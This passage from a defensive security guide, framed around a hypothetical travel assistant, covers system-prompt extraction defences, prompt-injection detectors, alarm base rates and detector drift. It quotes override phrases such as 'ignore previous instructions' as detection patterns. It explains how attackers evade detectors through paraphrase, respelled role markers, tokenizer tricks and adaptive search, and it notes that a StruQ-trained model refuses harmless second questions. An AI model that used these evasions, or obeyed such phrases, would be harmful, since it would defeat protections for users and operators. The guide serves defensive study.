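where |S| is the number of system prompts it might have to represent, each with different behaviour, R is the largest size a number can have, and η is the smallest difference that matters. They use this to explain why replacements take longer to train than their own defence. But the bound is very easy to meet. Even if each number could take only two distinguishable values, eight vectors of 4,096 numbers could represent 2³²⁷⁶⁸ prompts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are only about 2¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

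### Why written prohibitions fail

Yang and colleagues wanted to keep the readable prompt and make the prohibition in it work better, so they studied how models process it. Before a model writes a token, its attention mechanism determines how much each earlier token contributes. It compares a vector q for the current position with a vector kᵢ for each earlier token i, which gives a score zᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d, where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

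aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The researchers combined 10 system prompts, 100 prohibitions and 200 extraction queries, which gave 200,000 cases for each of three small models. In each case, they calculated the prohibition's share of attention:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

Here A_def is the average attention from the reply's tokens to the prohibition's tokens, and A_adv is their average attention to the tokens of the attacker's query. The share tended to be lower when extraction succeeded than when it failed, and the difference was visible from the reply's first token. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

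They traced the imbalance through the calculation. The model's representations of the prohibition and the query were about equally strong, and the scores differed only a little. Most scores were negative, so those tokens got hardly any attention. On Llama-2-7B, 1.54% of the query's tokens had a score of zero or higher, compared with 1.39% of the prohibition's, and these scores averaged 0.335 and 0.242. Softmax then widened the gap because it is exponential. The researchers approximate the ratio of the query's total attention to the prohibition's as

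exp(μ_A − μ_D) × (N_A × ρ_A) / (N_D × ρ_D),

where A stands for the query and D for the prohibition, μ is the average non-negative score, N is the number of tokens, and ρ is the share of them with non-negative scores.

If the query and the prohibition are equally long, the published averages imply that the query receives about 1.2 times as much attention as the prohibition on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 1.6 times as much on Mistral-7B. This favors the attacker but hardly explains why a prohibition would lose all its influence. The real gap may be larger, since a few tokens with very high scores can receive far more attention than the average suggests.

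These comparisons also don't show that the shift in attention causes the leak. A well-worded query might both draw the model's attention and make it more likely to comply. The evidence for a causal role comes from the defence Yang and colleagues built on the idea.

### Strengthen the prohibition with AREA

Their defence, AREA (short for attention re-anchoring), keeps the system prompt and adds a soft prompt that makes the model attend more to the prohibition. It works like this:

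1. The developer adds a prohibition to the end of the system prompt, including a fixed sentence with which the model should refuse.
2. Eight trainable vectors go between the prohibition and the user's message.
3. Training adjusts only these vectors, to minimise L_t + 0.5 × L_b + L_u.
4. In production, the server inserts the finished vectors into every conversation.

The three terms of the sum pull in different directions:

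- L_t = −log(A_def / A_usr), averaged over harmless questions, falls as the first token of the reply gives more attention to the prohibition relative to the user's message.
- L_b = −log P(refusal sentence | extraction query) falls as the fixed refusal becomes more likely.
- L_u is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with the original prompt and with the defended one. The researchers calculate it on harmless questions so that normal answers change as little as possible.

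Training used 200 general questions and only 20 extraction queries. It took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor.

When the researchers trained the soft prompt for Llama-3.1-8B without the attention term, more of the system prompt leaked, and the model sometimes refused at first but complied later in the same reply. Random vectors gave almost no protection, so the benefit came from training the vectors, not just from adding them to the input. But leakage rose even more without the refusal term, and removing the attention term from training may change the soft prompt in other ways. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change only the attention, as Kwon did by blocking attention to a forced opening. Attention drift therefore plausibly contributes to leaks, but the experiments don't establish that it is the main cause.

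### Compare protection with usefulness

Yang and colleagues built the LeakBench benchmark to compare AREA with other defences. It has 50 system prompts based on public collections, 200 extraction queries per model, and about 5,000 harmless questions. GPT-4.1 rated how much of the prompt each extraction revealed and how useful the answers to harmless questions were, both from 1 to 10. A good defence has a low leak score and a high usefulness score.

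| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B: leak | Llama-3.1-8B: usefulness | Mistral-7B: leak | Mistral-7B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prohibition | 6.14 | 7.64 | 5.76 | 6.64 |
| Fake prompt as a decoy | 6.20 | 7.21 | 5.25 | 6.30 |
| Long meaningless text before the prompt | 5.63 | 7.42 | 5.67 | 6.26 |
| Limit on the length of quotations | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.39 | 7.09 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 2.53 | 4.45 |
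| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | not tested | not tested |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 1.95 | 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 2.06 | 6.27 |

The decoy and the meaningless text hardly improved on a plain prohibition, and the limit on quotations did worse than the prohibition. PromptKeeper made answers clearly less useful on both models and prevented few leaks on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompt obfuscation and SysVec stopped nearly all leaks but reduced usefulness about as much as PromptKeeper. AREA allowed slightly more leaks than those two but preserved most of the usefulness. It also best balanced preventing leaks with keeping answers useful in tests on four other models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

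This comparison may favour AREA, because the same team built the benchmark and the defence. For instance, the team trained prompt obfuscation on general-knowledge questions, as its developers had done in a case study. Training it on questions about each application might have preserved more of that application's functions. The team didn't include ProxyPrompt, so its 94.70% isn't comparable with any number in the table.

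The same team also tested AREA and prompt obfuscation on three agents built on Qwen3-30B. Prompt obfuscation preserved the behaviour of the agent that mainly plays a character, but damaged the behaviour of the other two, one with many detailed rules and one that looks up documents. AREA kept all three working about as well as they did without a defence. This result probably matters more to the travel company than the benchmark scores do, because its assistant has to follow rules and use tools.

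### What happens when attackers adapt

AREA's developers also tested it against four kinds of query they wrote to exploit its weaknesses, for example by putting a long harmless text before the request or asking for encoded output. These queries had average leak scores between 6.09 and 7.54 on an undefended model and between 1.00 and 1.34 with AREA.

An attacking language model that kept rewriting its queries was harder to defend against. When it could use only the replies to guide its rewrites, leakage under AREA rose slightly over time. Prompt obfuscation and SysVec leaked less than AREA in this test.

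In the hardest test, the researchers compared each reply with the true prompt and always kept the best query. After 90 rounds, the extracted text's similarity to the prompt reached about 0.67. Models protected only by a written prohibition score 0.63 to 0.68 on this measure in the ordinary LeakBench test. A real attacker can't compare replies with the true prompt, and most of the extracted text was paraphrase, but a paraphrase would be enough to reveal a commission or a rule. Reducing the weight of L_u in training restored some of the protection.

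Few of these defences have strong independent evidence behind them:

| Defence | What it needs | Main cost | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prohibition | Access to the prompt's text | Almost none | Two research teams, both with weak results |
| Attack-aware prohibition | A description of likely attacks | A longer prompt that can itself leak | Zheng and colleagues, who wrote both the instruction and the attacks |
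| Hardening against encodings | One rewrite by a reasoning model | Unknown effect on usefulness | Its own developers, with fixed attacks |
| PromptKeeper | Token probabilities | False alarms and rewritten replies | AREA's developers, with fixed attacks |
| Prompt obfuscation | Vector input; 31 to 39 minutes of training per prompt | Lost functions | AREA's developers, including adaptive attacks |
| SysVec | Access to the model's middle layers; 12 to 30 minutes per prompt | Lost functions | AREA's developers, including adaptive attacks |
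| ProxyPrompt | A separate proxy for each prompt | Little loss of task performance, according to its developers | Its own developers |
| AREA | Vector input; about 9 minutes per prompt | Slightly less useful answers | Its own developers, including adaptive attacks |

### Choose by what you control

The travel company rents its model through an API, so it can change its prompt and its own server but can't add vectors to the model's input. It should move the commission list and the approval check to the server, rewrite its confidentiality rules to cover every format, and filter replies for any specific facts that remain in the prompt.

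A platform that hosts other people's applications can also scan new prompts for keys and personal data, and give developers somewhere else to store credentials. It should tell developers that users can extract prompts. Yang and colleagues wrote to 368 developers, and many of those who replied were surprised to learn this. The platform can use AREA without changing a model that many applications share, but training for 10,000 prompts would take about 1,500 hours on one graphics processor, and every edited prompt would need new training. It therefore makes sense to offer AREA only for prompts whose owners would lose something from a leak.

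An operator who hosts the model for a single product can use any of these defences, including those that change the model's inner layers. But the prompt has to stay on the operator's server. Developers recovered Claude Code's prompts by decompiling the package that users install, and no defence inside a model can prevent that.

| Deployer | Do first | Add if the remaining text is worth protecting | Assume even then |
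|---|---|---|---|
| API customer | Move secrets, private data and permission checks to your own server | Explicit confidentiality rules for every format; a filter for specific facts | A determined user can read the prompt |
| Platform operator | Scan prompts for keys and personal data; provide credential storage; warn developers | AREA for valuable prompts, after tests on the platform's own model | Persistent attackers can still get paraphrases |
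| Self-hosting operator | Move secrets and checks out of the prompt; keep the prompt out of software that users install | AREA if the agent has many rules or tools; a replacement such as ProxyPrompt or SysVec if secrecy matters more than some lost functions | Users can infer many of the rules from normal answers |

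## Build a detector and know what it matches

The travel company's server can also run a detector, a program that checks text entering or leaving the model and flags likely attacks. Its recall is the share of attacks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Both depend on where the detector runs and which features of the text it matches. Even a detector with high recall and a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare.

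### Where to put it

| Place | What the detector can find there | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Requests for hidden instructions or a chosen opening; typed role markers | Anything in a web page or an email |
| Tool output, before the model reads it | Forged turns and other instructions from strangers | Attacks by the user |
| Replies and tool calls | Text from the system prompt; bookings the user never approved | Attacks that haven't yet affected the output |
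| The sequence of one user's queries | Repeated rewording and gradual questioning | A single query that works at once; queries spread over several accounts |

Tool output is the most important text to check in the travel assistant, and it's easy to miss some of it. OpenRouter's free detector scans the text of every message, whatever its role, and tool-call arguments sent as strings. It doesn't scan files, images or the model's reasoning. It also skips several formats that providers use for search results and documents, so some retrieved text reaches the model unchecked. The company running the travel assistant can test coverage by adding a phrase that the detector should flag to each tool's output.

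*Security scanner for LLM prompts* describes Vigil, an experimental open-source tool that adds a random string, called a canary token, to the system prompt and checks replies for it. If the token appears, the prompt has leaked. Vigil can also instruct the model to include the token in every reply. A missing token then suggests that something has diverted the model from its instructions. Like other exact matches, the token check misses translated or paraphrased leaks.

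### Four kinds of attack wording

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, formulas that describe sets of strings. Zeph's *patterns.rs* (2026), a file from an open-source agent, contains 27 such rules for untrusted input and 7 for the model's output. The file is short enough that a reader can check exactly what each rule matches.

**Claims that earlier instructions are void.** One rule matches "ignore" followed by "instructions", with only "all", "any", "previous" or "prior" allowed in between. Another matches "forget" followed by "everything" or "all", so it flags a guest who writes that she'll never forget all the kindness of the staff. A third matches "you are now", which is meant to catch attempts to give the model a new persona but also flags an email saying "You are now booked into a sea-view room". An order to ignore "earlier" instructions matches none of the 27 rules. A review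 claiming that the company changed its policy last week and no longer asks guests for approval has the same aim but doesn't mention instructions, and it wouldn't match any rule either.

Zeph's rules for detecting requests to repeat or reveal instructions match verbs such as "show", "print" and "reveal" combined with "system prompt" or "your instructions". They therefore also match a transfer company's advice to "print your instructions before you travel" and, if the detector scans the system prompt, a developer's own rule to "never reveal your instructions". A request to translate or proofread everything above can extract the same text without using any of these phrases.

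Rules can match **role markers and speaker labels** by their spelling, but they also flag harmless text and miss some forgeries. One of Zeph's rules matches role names in plain angle brackets, so it also flags a login manual that uses "user" in brackets as a placeholder. It misses the role markers of Qwen3 and several other model families, which have a vertical bar inside each bracket. The tokenizer check described earlier protects better against those. OpenRouter's detector reports any line that begins with "System:" as an attempt to imitate a system message, so it would flag a hotel page with the line "System: central air conditioning". Neither rule can find a forged user message that imitates the user's style and has no label or marker.

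**Demands for a fixed opening or exact reply.** Zeph has no rule for these, so a company would have to write its own. The rule could look for "begin", "start" or "reply" near a quoted phrase, perhaps with "exactly" or "only". It would also match a clinic's reminder to reply "YES" to confirm an appointment, and a user who wants an email to begin with "Dear Ms Ortega". It would miss a sample conversation in which the assistant always opens with the attacker's words, a form whose first line is already filled in, and a prefill, which doesn't demand anything.

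How strongly a match suggests an attack depends on where it appears. Users often ask for a reply to begin a particular way, so a match in a user message is weak evidence. A match in a hotel's web page is stronger evidence, because there is much less reason for such a page to include instructions on how to begin a reply.

Agent Threat Rules is an open format for detection rules. According to Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules*, each rule specifies which input it inspects, such as the user's text or a tool call's arguments, and includes test texts that it should match and others that it shouldn't. The travel company could use this format and add the review about the kind staff to the texts that shouldn't match. It should collect such examples from its own traffic, because a rule that works well for a coding agent may work badly on hotel pages.

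Socket's *agent-threat-rules* lists 450 rules and a recall of 97.1% on garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing models with known attacks. This recall means little without a false positive rate measured on realistic traffic, because a rule that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

Zeph's developer describes the rules as advisory and relies mainly on a separate component that blocks tools. OpenRouter likewise says that its detector isn't a security boundary. Rules are still useful because they're fast, need little compute and are easy to understand, so when one fails, a developer can see why and change it.

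### Match meaning instead of exact words

Some detectors compare new text with a collection of known attacks. Vigil converts both to embeddings and measures the distance between them. In its documentation, an order to ignore "previous" instructions has a distance of almost zero from the identical entry, 0.03 from a version with "earlier" and 0.07 from one with "preceding". A detector like this could find variants that Zeph's rule misses. It still needs a similar attack in its collection, and a harmless security article may also be close to a known attack.

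A trained classifier learns from many attacks and harmless texts. For an input x it calculates a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and flags x if

s(x) ≥ θ,

where the developer chooses the threshold θ. Lowering θ increases recall but also increases false positives. A classifier can recognise wording that nobody listed in advance, but it doesn't give a readable reason for its decision. A developer can't correct it by editing one phrase either, and has to collect more examples and retrain it, or change θ for every text.

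### What Prompt Guard is designed to find

Meta publishes free classifiers called Prompt Guard. Version 2, the one in Meta's current documentation, comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, version 2 flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed.

Version 1 of Meta's Prompt Guard also had an "injection" label for text that might get a model to follow unintended instructions. *Prompt Guard 86M* gives the example of a polite request to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the label in version 2 because the category was too broad to be useful.

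That was a reasonable choice for a general tool, since harmless text is full of instructions. But a dishonest hotel owner may well use a polite request like this one, which doesn't try to override anything, so the travel company shouldn't expect Prompt Guard 2 to detect it.

Meta tested the models on a private collection of attacks and harmless texts that it hadn't used in training. It also tested them on AgentDojo, with each detector set so that the agent lost 3% of its usefulness.

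| Model | AUROC, English | Recall at a 1% false positive rate, English | Attacks prevented on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 81.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 78.4% |

Version 1 has an excellent AUROC but finds only about a fifth of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that would flag too much harmless text to be usable, so recall at an acceptable false positive rate is more useful for comparing detectors. Meta attributes the improvement mainly to a training change that penalises the model for being overconfident about harmless examples. This helps it with harmless texts unlike those it has trained on.

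*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports much less favourable results for Prompt Guard 2 on prompt extraction. The detector caught 91% to 97% of the queries from two collections, but only about 57% of PLeak's and 35% of those from LeakAgent, an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. Its false positive rate ranged from 3.4% to 12.5%. The researchers used the released settings and were comparing it with their own detector, so tuning might have improved these results. But the low recall isn't surprising, since DataSentinel also missed most extraction queries.

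Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts have to go through in segments. A hotel page of 5,000 tokens needs ten. If each segment had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the chances were independent, the chance for the whole page would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

The company should measure the false positive rate on whole pages. It should also let the segments overlap, in case a boundary splits an attack.

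### What Prompt Shields is designed to find

Prompt Shields is Microsoft's hosted detector for customers of its Foundry platform. It has one classifier for attacks by users and another for attacks in documents, including emails and web pages. Customers choose whether to scan user input, tool responses or both. If the travel company scanned only user input, Prompt Shields would not check reviews that arrive through a tool.

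Microsoft's documentation includes a category for imitation conversations, "embedding a conversation mockup", which covers both user prompts and documents. It defines these as made-up turns that tell the model to disregard its rules. This is close to a forged turn, but a fake user message that only approves a booking doesn't tell the model to disregard anything. The company should test that case before relying on Microsoft's category.

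The other categories for user messages are attempts to change the system's rules, role-play, and encoded requests. The list for documents also includes fraud, malware and information gathering. Neither list has a category for forced openings, and the user list has no separate category for prompt extraction. Prompt Shields may still flag some of these attacks, but the documentation gives no recall or false positive rate for any category.

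Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources from document scanning if they cause false alarms. This could be a mistake for the travel company, which may trust a partner hotel's website even though strangers write the reviews on it.

### Look for attacks across several queries

To find gradual extractions, Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, which compares the queries in a session. It reads only what the user sends and needs no access to the system prompt, the model or its replies. It works like this:

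1. A classifier scores each query separately. If the score is above 0.8, AdvGuard blocks the query immediately.
2. AdvGuard converts every remaining query to an embedding and finds the most similar earlier query in the session. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it links the two. The researchers set this threshold by comparing 10,000 harmless queries with each other, so that unrelated questions mostly stay unlinked.
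3. Linked queries form a cluster. Its score is s_C = Σ wᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ is the similarity of two linked queries i and j. Once a cluster has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with other clusters.
4. If it is, a graph classifier examines how the queries are connected. If it judges the cluster malicious, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

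The graph classifier uses information that the score leaves out. Suppose a cluster has five queries and four links, each with a similarity of 0.8. Its score is 3.2 whether the queries form a chain, where each rewords the one before it, or a star, where the other four all reword the first. AdvGuard redraws the cluster with each link as a point and joins two points if their links share a query. The chain now has three connections and the star has six, so the classifier can distinguish them.

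Neither shape alone is suspicious, so the classifier has to learn from examples which patterns tend to come from attacks. It receives only the connections and similarity values, not the words. If a traveller who rewords a hotel search forty times produces the same graph as an attacker, the classifier has to treat them alike.

| Test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks mixed with single questions | 91.1% to 100% | 0% to 3.4% |
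| Attacks mixed with conversations | 100% | 1.3% to 3.4% |
| New attack families | 99.9% to 100% | 0% |
| Single-query classifier only, mostly direct requests | 95.0% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.2% |
| Single-query classifier only, conversations | 69% | 1.9% to 18.3% |

Comparing queries helped in these tests. In conversations, the single-query classifier missed almost a third of the attacks, while the full system found all of them. Most of the gain came from the statistical test. Adding the graph classifier didn't increase recall, but in one set of conversations it reduced the false positive rate from 6.7% to 3.2%.

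To test AdvGuard on new attack families, the researchers left each of four families out of training in turn and tested AdvGuard on it. Average recall was 99.98%, with no false alarms, which is good evidence that AdvGuard doesn't depend on memorised wording. But all four families produce many similar queries, so a classifier that only uses similarity can detect a family it wasn't trained on. The test doesn't show how well AdvGuard would detect an attack made of a few very different questions.

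AdvGuard doesn't examine a cluster until it has 30 queries, so many real extractions, including most of JustAsk's, would finish before the graph could help. Until a cluster reaches that size, only the single-query classifier protects the prompt. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape detection.

PLeak may also have been easier to detect in the test than it would be in a real attack. Its search runs on the attacker's own model, so a real attacker needn't send the failed attempts to the target. In the mixed-traffic tests, the researchers sent the target every query the search had generated, which gave AdvGuard far more queries to connect.

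AdvGuard was also tested against PLeak and LeakAgent while these attacks adapted to the replies. The attacks recovered the exact prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, depending on the model, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. Partial leaks were harder to prevent. On Qwen2.5, the text LeakAgent recovered still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52 with AdvGuard, compared with 0.94 without a defence.

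AdvGuard doesn't cover attacks that arrive only in documents or tool output, so it can't protect the travel assistant from malicious hotel reviews. It also assumes the attacker stays within one session and doesn't work with other accounts. Nayan and colleagues argue that spreading queries over several identities makes an attack slower and less efficient. That may deter some attackers, but new accounts cost almost nothing on many services.

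### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the travel company's agents receive a million tool results a day and 100 of them contain attacks. The detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, which would be good by the standards of the tests above.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless results | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

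Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of texts that are attacks, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Even perfect recall would add only five real alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%.

Test results can hide this problem because attacks are far more common in tests than in normal traffic. In Nayan and colleagues' mixed-traffic tests, one query in ten was an attack. If only one in 10,000 were an attack, a false positive rate of 3.4% would produce about 340 false alarms for every attack. AdvGuard can end the session when it raises an alarm, so many ordinary customers could lose their conversations.

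Narrow rules may have very low false positive rates. One rule in CloneGuard, a tool for coding agents, had a rate of 0.0024% on 208,127 real sessions, or about five false positives. This figure comes from the tool's developer and doesn't measure how many attacks the rule finds.

### Decide what an alarm should do

Blocking every flagged result would remove 9,999 harmless texts a day. If an assistant reads twenty hotel pages per request, and each page has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of requests would lose at least one page. Automatic blocking therefore makes sense only for rules with hardly any false positives, or where losing the text doesn't matter much.

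OpenRouter and Microsoft let customers record alarms without blocking anything. OpenRouter recommends starting this way and blocking only once the false positive rate on real traffic is acceptable. Until then, flagged text still reaches the model, so the agent needs other protection.

SourcePulse's *claude-hooks by lasso-security* describes an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent that has a milder response to suspicious tool outputs. It adds a warning to the model's context and lets the agent continue. A false alarm then does little harm, but the protection depends on whether the model acts on the warning.

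The travel company can do better by limiting the agent's actions after an alarm. The agent could still read and recommend hotels, but the server would require the user's confirmation before the agent sent any data out or changed a booking. If 2% of the falsely flagged results came before such an action, this would cause about 200 unnecessary confirmations a day instead of 9,999 missing texts. The 2% is invented, so the company would have to measure its own rate. Microsoft (2025) similarly describes detection as one part of a defence that also includes preventive measures, user consent and fixed blocks on known ways to steal data.

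You can run a slower detector on only the texts that the fast one flags. If it had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% on those texts, it would flag about 86 attacks and 100 harmless texts. Nearly half of its alarms would be real, but it would miss about nine attacks that the fast detector caught. The improvement may be much smaller in practice, because two classifiers trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes. A better second check would use different information, such as whether the agent tried to do something the user hadn't asked for.

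People can't review all the alarms from a single detector either. At two minutes each, 10,094 alarms would take about 336 hours, or a full day's work for 42 people. The same hotel review may appear in hundreds of tool results, so the company should group identical texts and check each one once. Reviewers should start with texts that came before an attempt to make a payment or send data.

The log should record the source of each flagged text, the rule or score that flagged it, and what the agent did next. It should also show which texts the agent received unscanned, because a log with no flags could mean that the detector isn't checking a tool.

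To measure recall, the company should run known attacks against a test copy of the agent and count how many the detector flags. Checking a sample of unflagged results would work poorly, because only 5 of the 989,906 in the example contain attacks and a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none. The company can measure false positives on real traffic, where nearly every alarm will be false.

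## Keep the detector current

When the travel company measures recall with known attacks, the result applies only to those attacks and to the agent as it was on that day. If nobody maintains the detector, its recall will probably fall as attacks and models change. The company may not notice, because a missed attack doesn't raise an alarm.

### Why pattern lists age

Some of the reasons a detector goes out of date have nothing to do with attackers. New model families bring new chat templates, and sometimes new roles. A list of rules written before models had a reasoning role couldn't have included one against forged reasoning. A list of role markers also needs entries for every model family, and attackers can use ordinary tokens in place of the markers. In *MetaBreak*, these tokens differ between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

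A better model can also make old attacks work, because it may follow instructions in a language or cipher that its predecessor couldn't read.

A second problem is that an attacker can word the same instruction in a practically unlimited number of ways. If it has eight important words and there are three ways to express each, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 versions, before counting changes in word order, translations or encodings. The company can decode common formats before it scans, but decoding doesn't help it detect paraphrases. Broader rules catch more paraphrases but also flag more harmless text.

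The detector and the agent's model may also split the same text into different tokens. *TokenBreak* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this difference by slightly changing a word's spelling. The detector has learned to associate certain tokens with attacks, and the new spelling can make its tokenizer split the word into unfamiliar ones. The detector then classifies the text as harmless, while the agent's model still interprets the word correctly. The attack works only on detectors whose tokenizers split text in certain ways.

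According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers recommend detectors with Unigram tokenizers where possible. These tokenizers split a text in the most probable way, so an altered spelling is less likely to disrupt the split.

Publishing a detector's rules also helps attackers. Anyone can download Zeph's rules or Prompt Guard and rewrite an attack until it goes undetected, without sending the target any requests. But secrecy may not add much protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes one of the same tool calls again, MELON flags the tool output as containing an injection. With Llama-3.3-70B, an automated attack succeeded 95% of the time with knowledge of how MELON worked and still succeeded 76% of the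 time without it.

The simplest forged turns copy a model's reserved markers, which a filter can catch with a list. Respelled markers get past that list, and text that only imitates the style of a role contains no marker to match. The list is still useful against people who copy old attacks.

### Trained detectors also rely on surface patterns

A classifier can learn from its training data to flag particular words, much as a written list would. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* with 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks. They measured how often five detectors flagged these prompts, then removed the words and measured again.

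| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged, with attack-like words | Same prompts without the words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for most of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms, though the numbers are small. Without the words, it wrongly flags 2 of the 113 prompts instead of 13. They make almost no difference to Deepset, which flags nearly all of these prompts anyway.

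The paper's abstract gives a much larger effect, an increase in false refusals of up to 50% from a single word. That number seems to come from comparing the 113 prompts with a different collection of harmless texts, of which Lakera Guard flagged 9.1%. Removing the words only lowered Lakera Guard's rate from 58.5% to 47.7%, so most of the gap between the two collections must have some other cause.

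Li and colleagues found another shortcut in models that developers had trained to resist injections. They put two harmless exam questions into one prompt. Llama-3 with StruQ training refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The original model refused the second 4% of the time. StruQ teaches a model to ignore extra instructions in data, so the model may have learned to reject whatever comes later. This would be a nuisance in a travel assistant, because people often ask for a hotel and a restaurant in the same message.

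These experiments measured refusals of harmless text, so they don't show how many attacks the defences miss. But if a detector reacts to a word in harmless text, it may well rely on that word to detect attacks too, and an attacker can leave the word out.

### How quickly a fixed detector falls behind

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a detector's performance declines over time. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules) and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

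They then retrained the detector every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts. In the other, the researchers treated the detector's own labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 95.8% of the jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining, and both retrained versions found 99.7%.

Surprisingly, retraining the detector on its own labels kept it current without any new human labels, but this depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. With only one week of that data instead of a month, the self-trained detector found 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than a detector that was never retrained (98.0%). Retraining only on the half of the data where the detector's predictions were least confident also did slightly worse than no retraining.

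The data also made gradual adaptation easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn at random from 76 templates, weighted by their popularity on a website for sharing them. The researchers paired each draw with a different harmful request, but the same templates recurred. The results therefore show how well a detector performs as known templates gain and lose popularity and new ones gradually appear.

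The self-trained detector did much worse when Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that weren't in the data. It caught 12% of attacks from GCG, which adds odd-looking text to a request, and 9% of those from AutoDAN. A company that tested only on later jailbreaks from the same sources would have expected it to catch nearly all of these attacks. AdvGuard did far better on unseen attack families, but those families all shared the repetition it detects.

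Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that ignores an attack's wording and looks at its effect:

1. If a reply is harmful, a model separates the user's prompt into the harmful request and the text around it.
2. The monitor puts ten other harmful requests into the same surrounding text.
3. If the replies include at least five different kinds of harm, the monitor classifies the text as a jailbreak.

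The monitor caught 59% of the GCG attacks and 40% of the AutoDAN attacks. It was worse than the self-trained detector on ordinary jailbreaks, but its performance stayed constant over the ten months. For the travel assistant, a similar signal would be an attempt to make a booking the user hasn't approved.

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. This assumption matters especially for self-training, because an attack that the detector classifies as harmless goes into the next training set with that label. An attacker could exploit this by submitting many such texts. The travel company could let the detector label routine traffic, but before using each new version, it should test that version on attacks that people have labelled.

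### When attackers study the defence

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. The defences used special prompts, training against attacks, detectors, or a secret the attacker doesn't know. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

They gave the attackers a large budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken and not how much effort it would take. They used these methods:

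- **Automated search.** A language model proposed new versions of an attack, guided by the results of earlier ones, with up to 800 queries per case. When the target was a detector, the search also received the detector's confidence score.
- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking model got five attempts in each of 32 sessions per case, and training adjusted its weights between sessions.
- **Gradient-based optimisation**, which they used against only one defence.
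- **A human competition** with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives results for the search on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The last column shows how often an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed its normal tasks with each defence.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: search | Gemini 2.5 Pro: normal tasks completed |
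|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74.2% |
| Spotlighting (marks parts of the input by source) | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 58.8% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39.2% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39.2% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 57.7% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a company that tested only with this attack could have concluded that the model needed no protection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely but failed against the search in most cases. PIGuard was the most resistant of the detectors, but it cut the number of normal tasks the agent completed by almost half.

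Even against the fixed attack, Prompt Guard only reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 26%, although it prevented most attacks in Meta's own AgentDojo test. Differences in the threshold and the attacks may explain the gap, but the travel company shouldn't assume that Meta's result will apply to its agent.

Training the model itself didn't help much more. The reinforcement learning attack beat StruQ in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, while the search succeeded 96% of the time.

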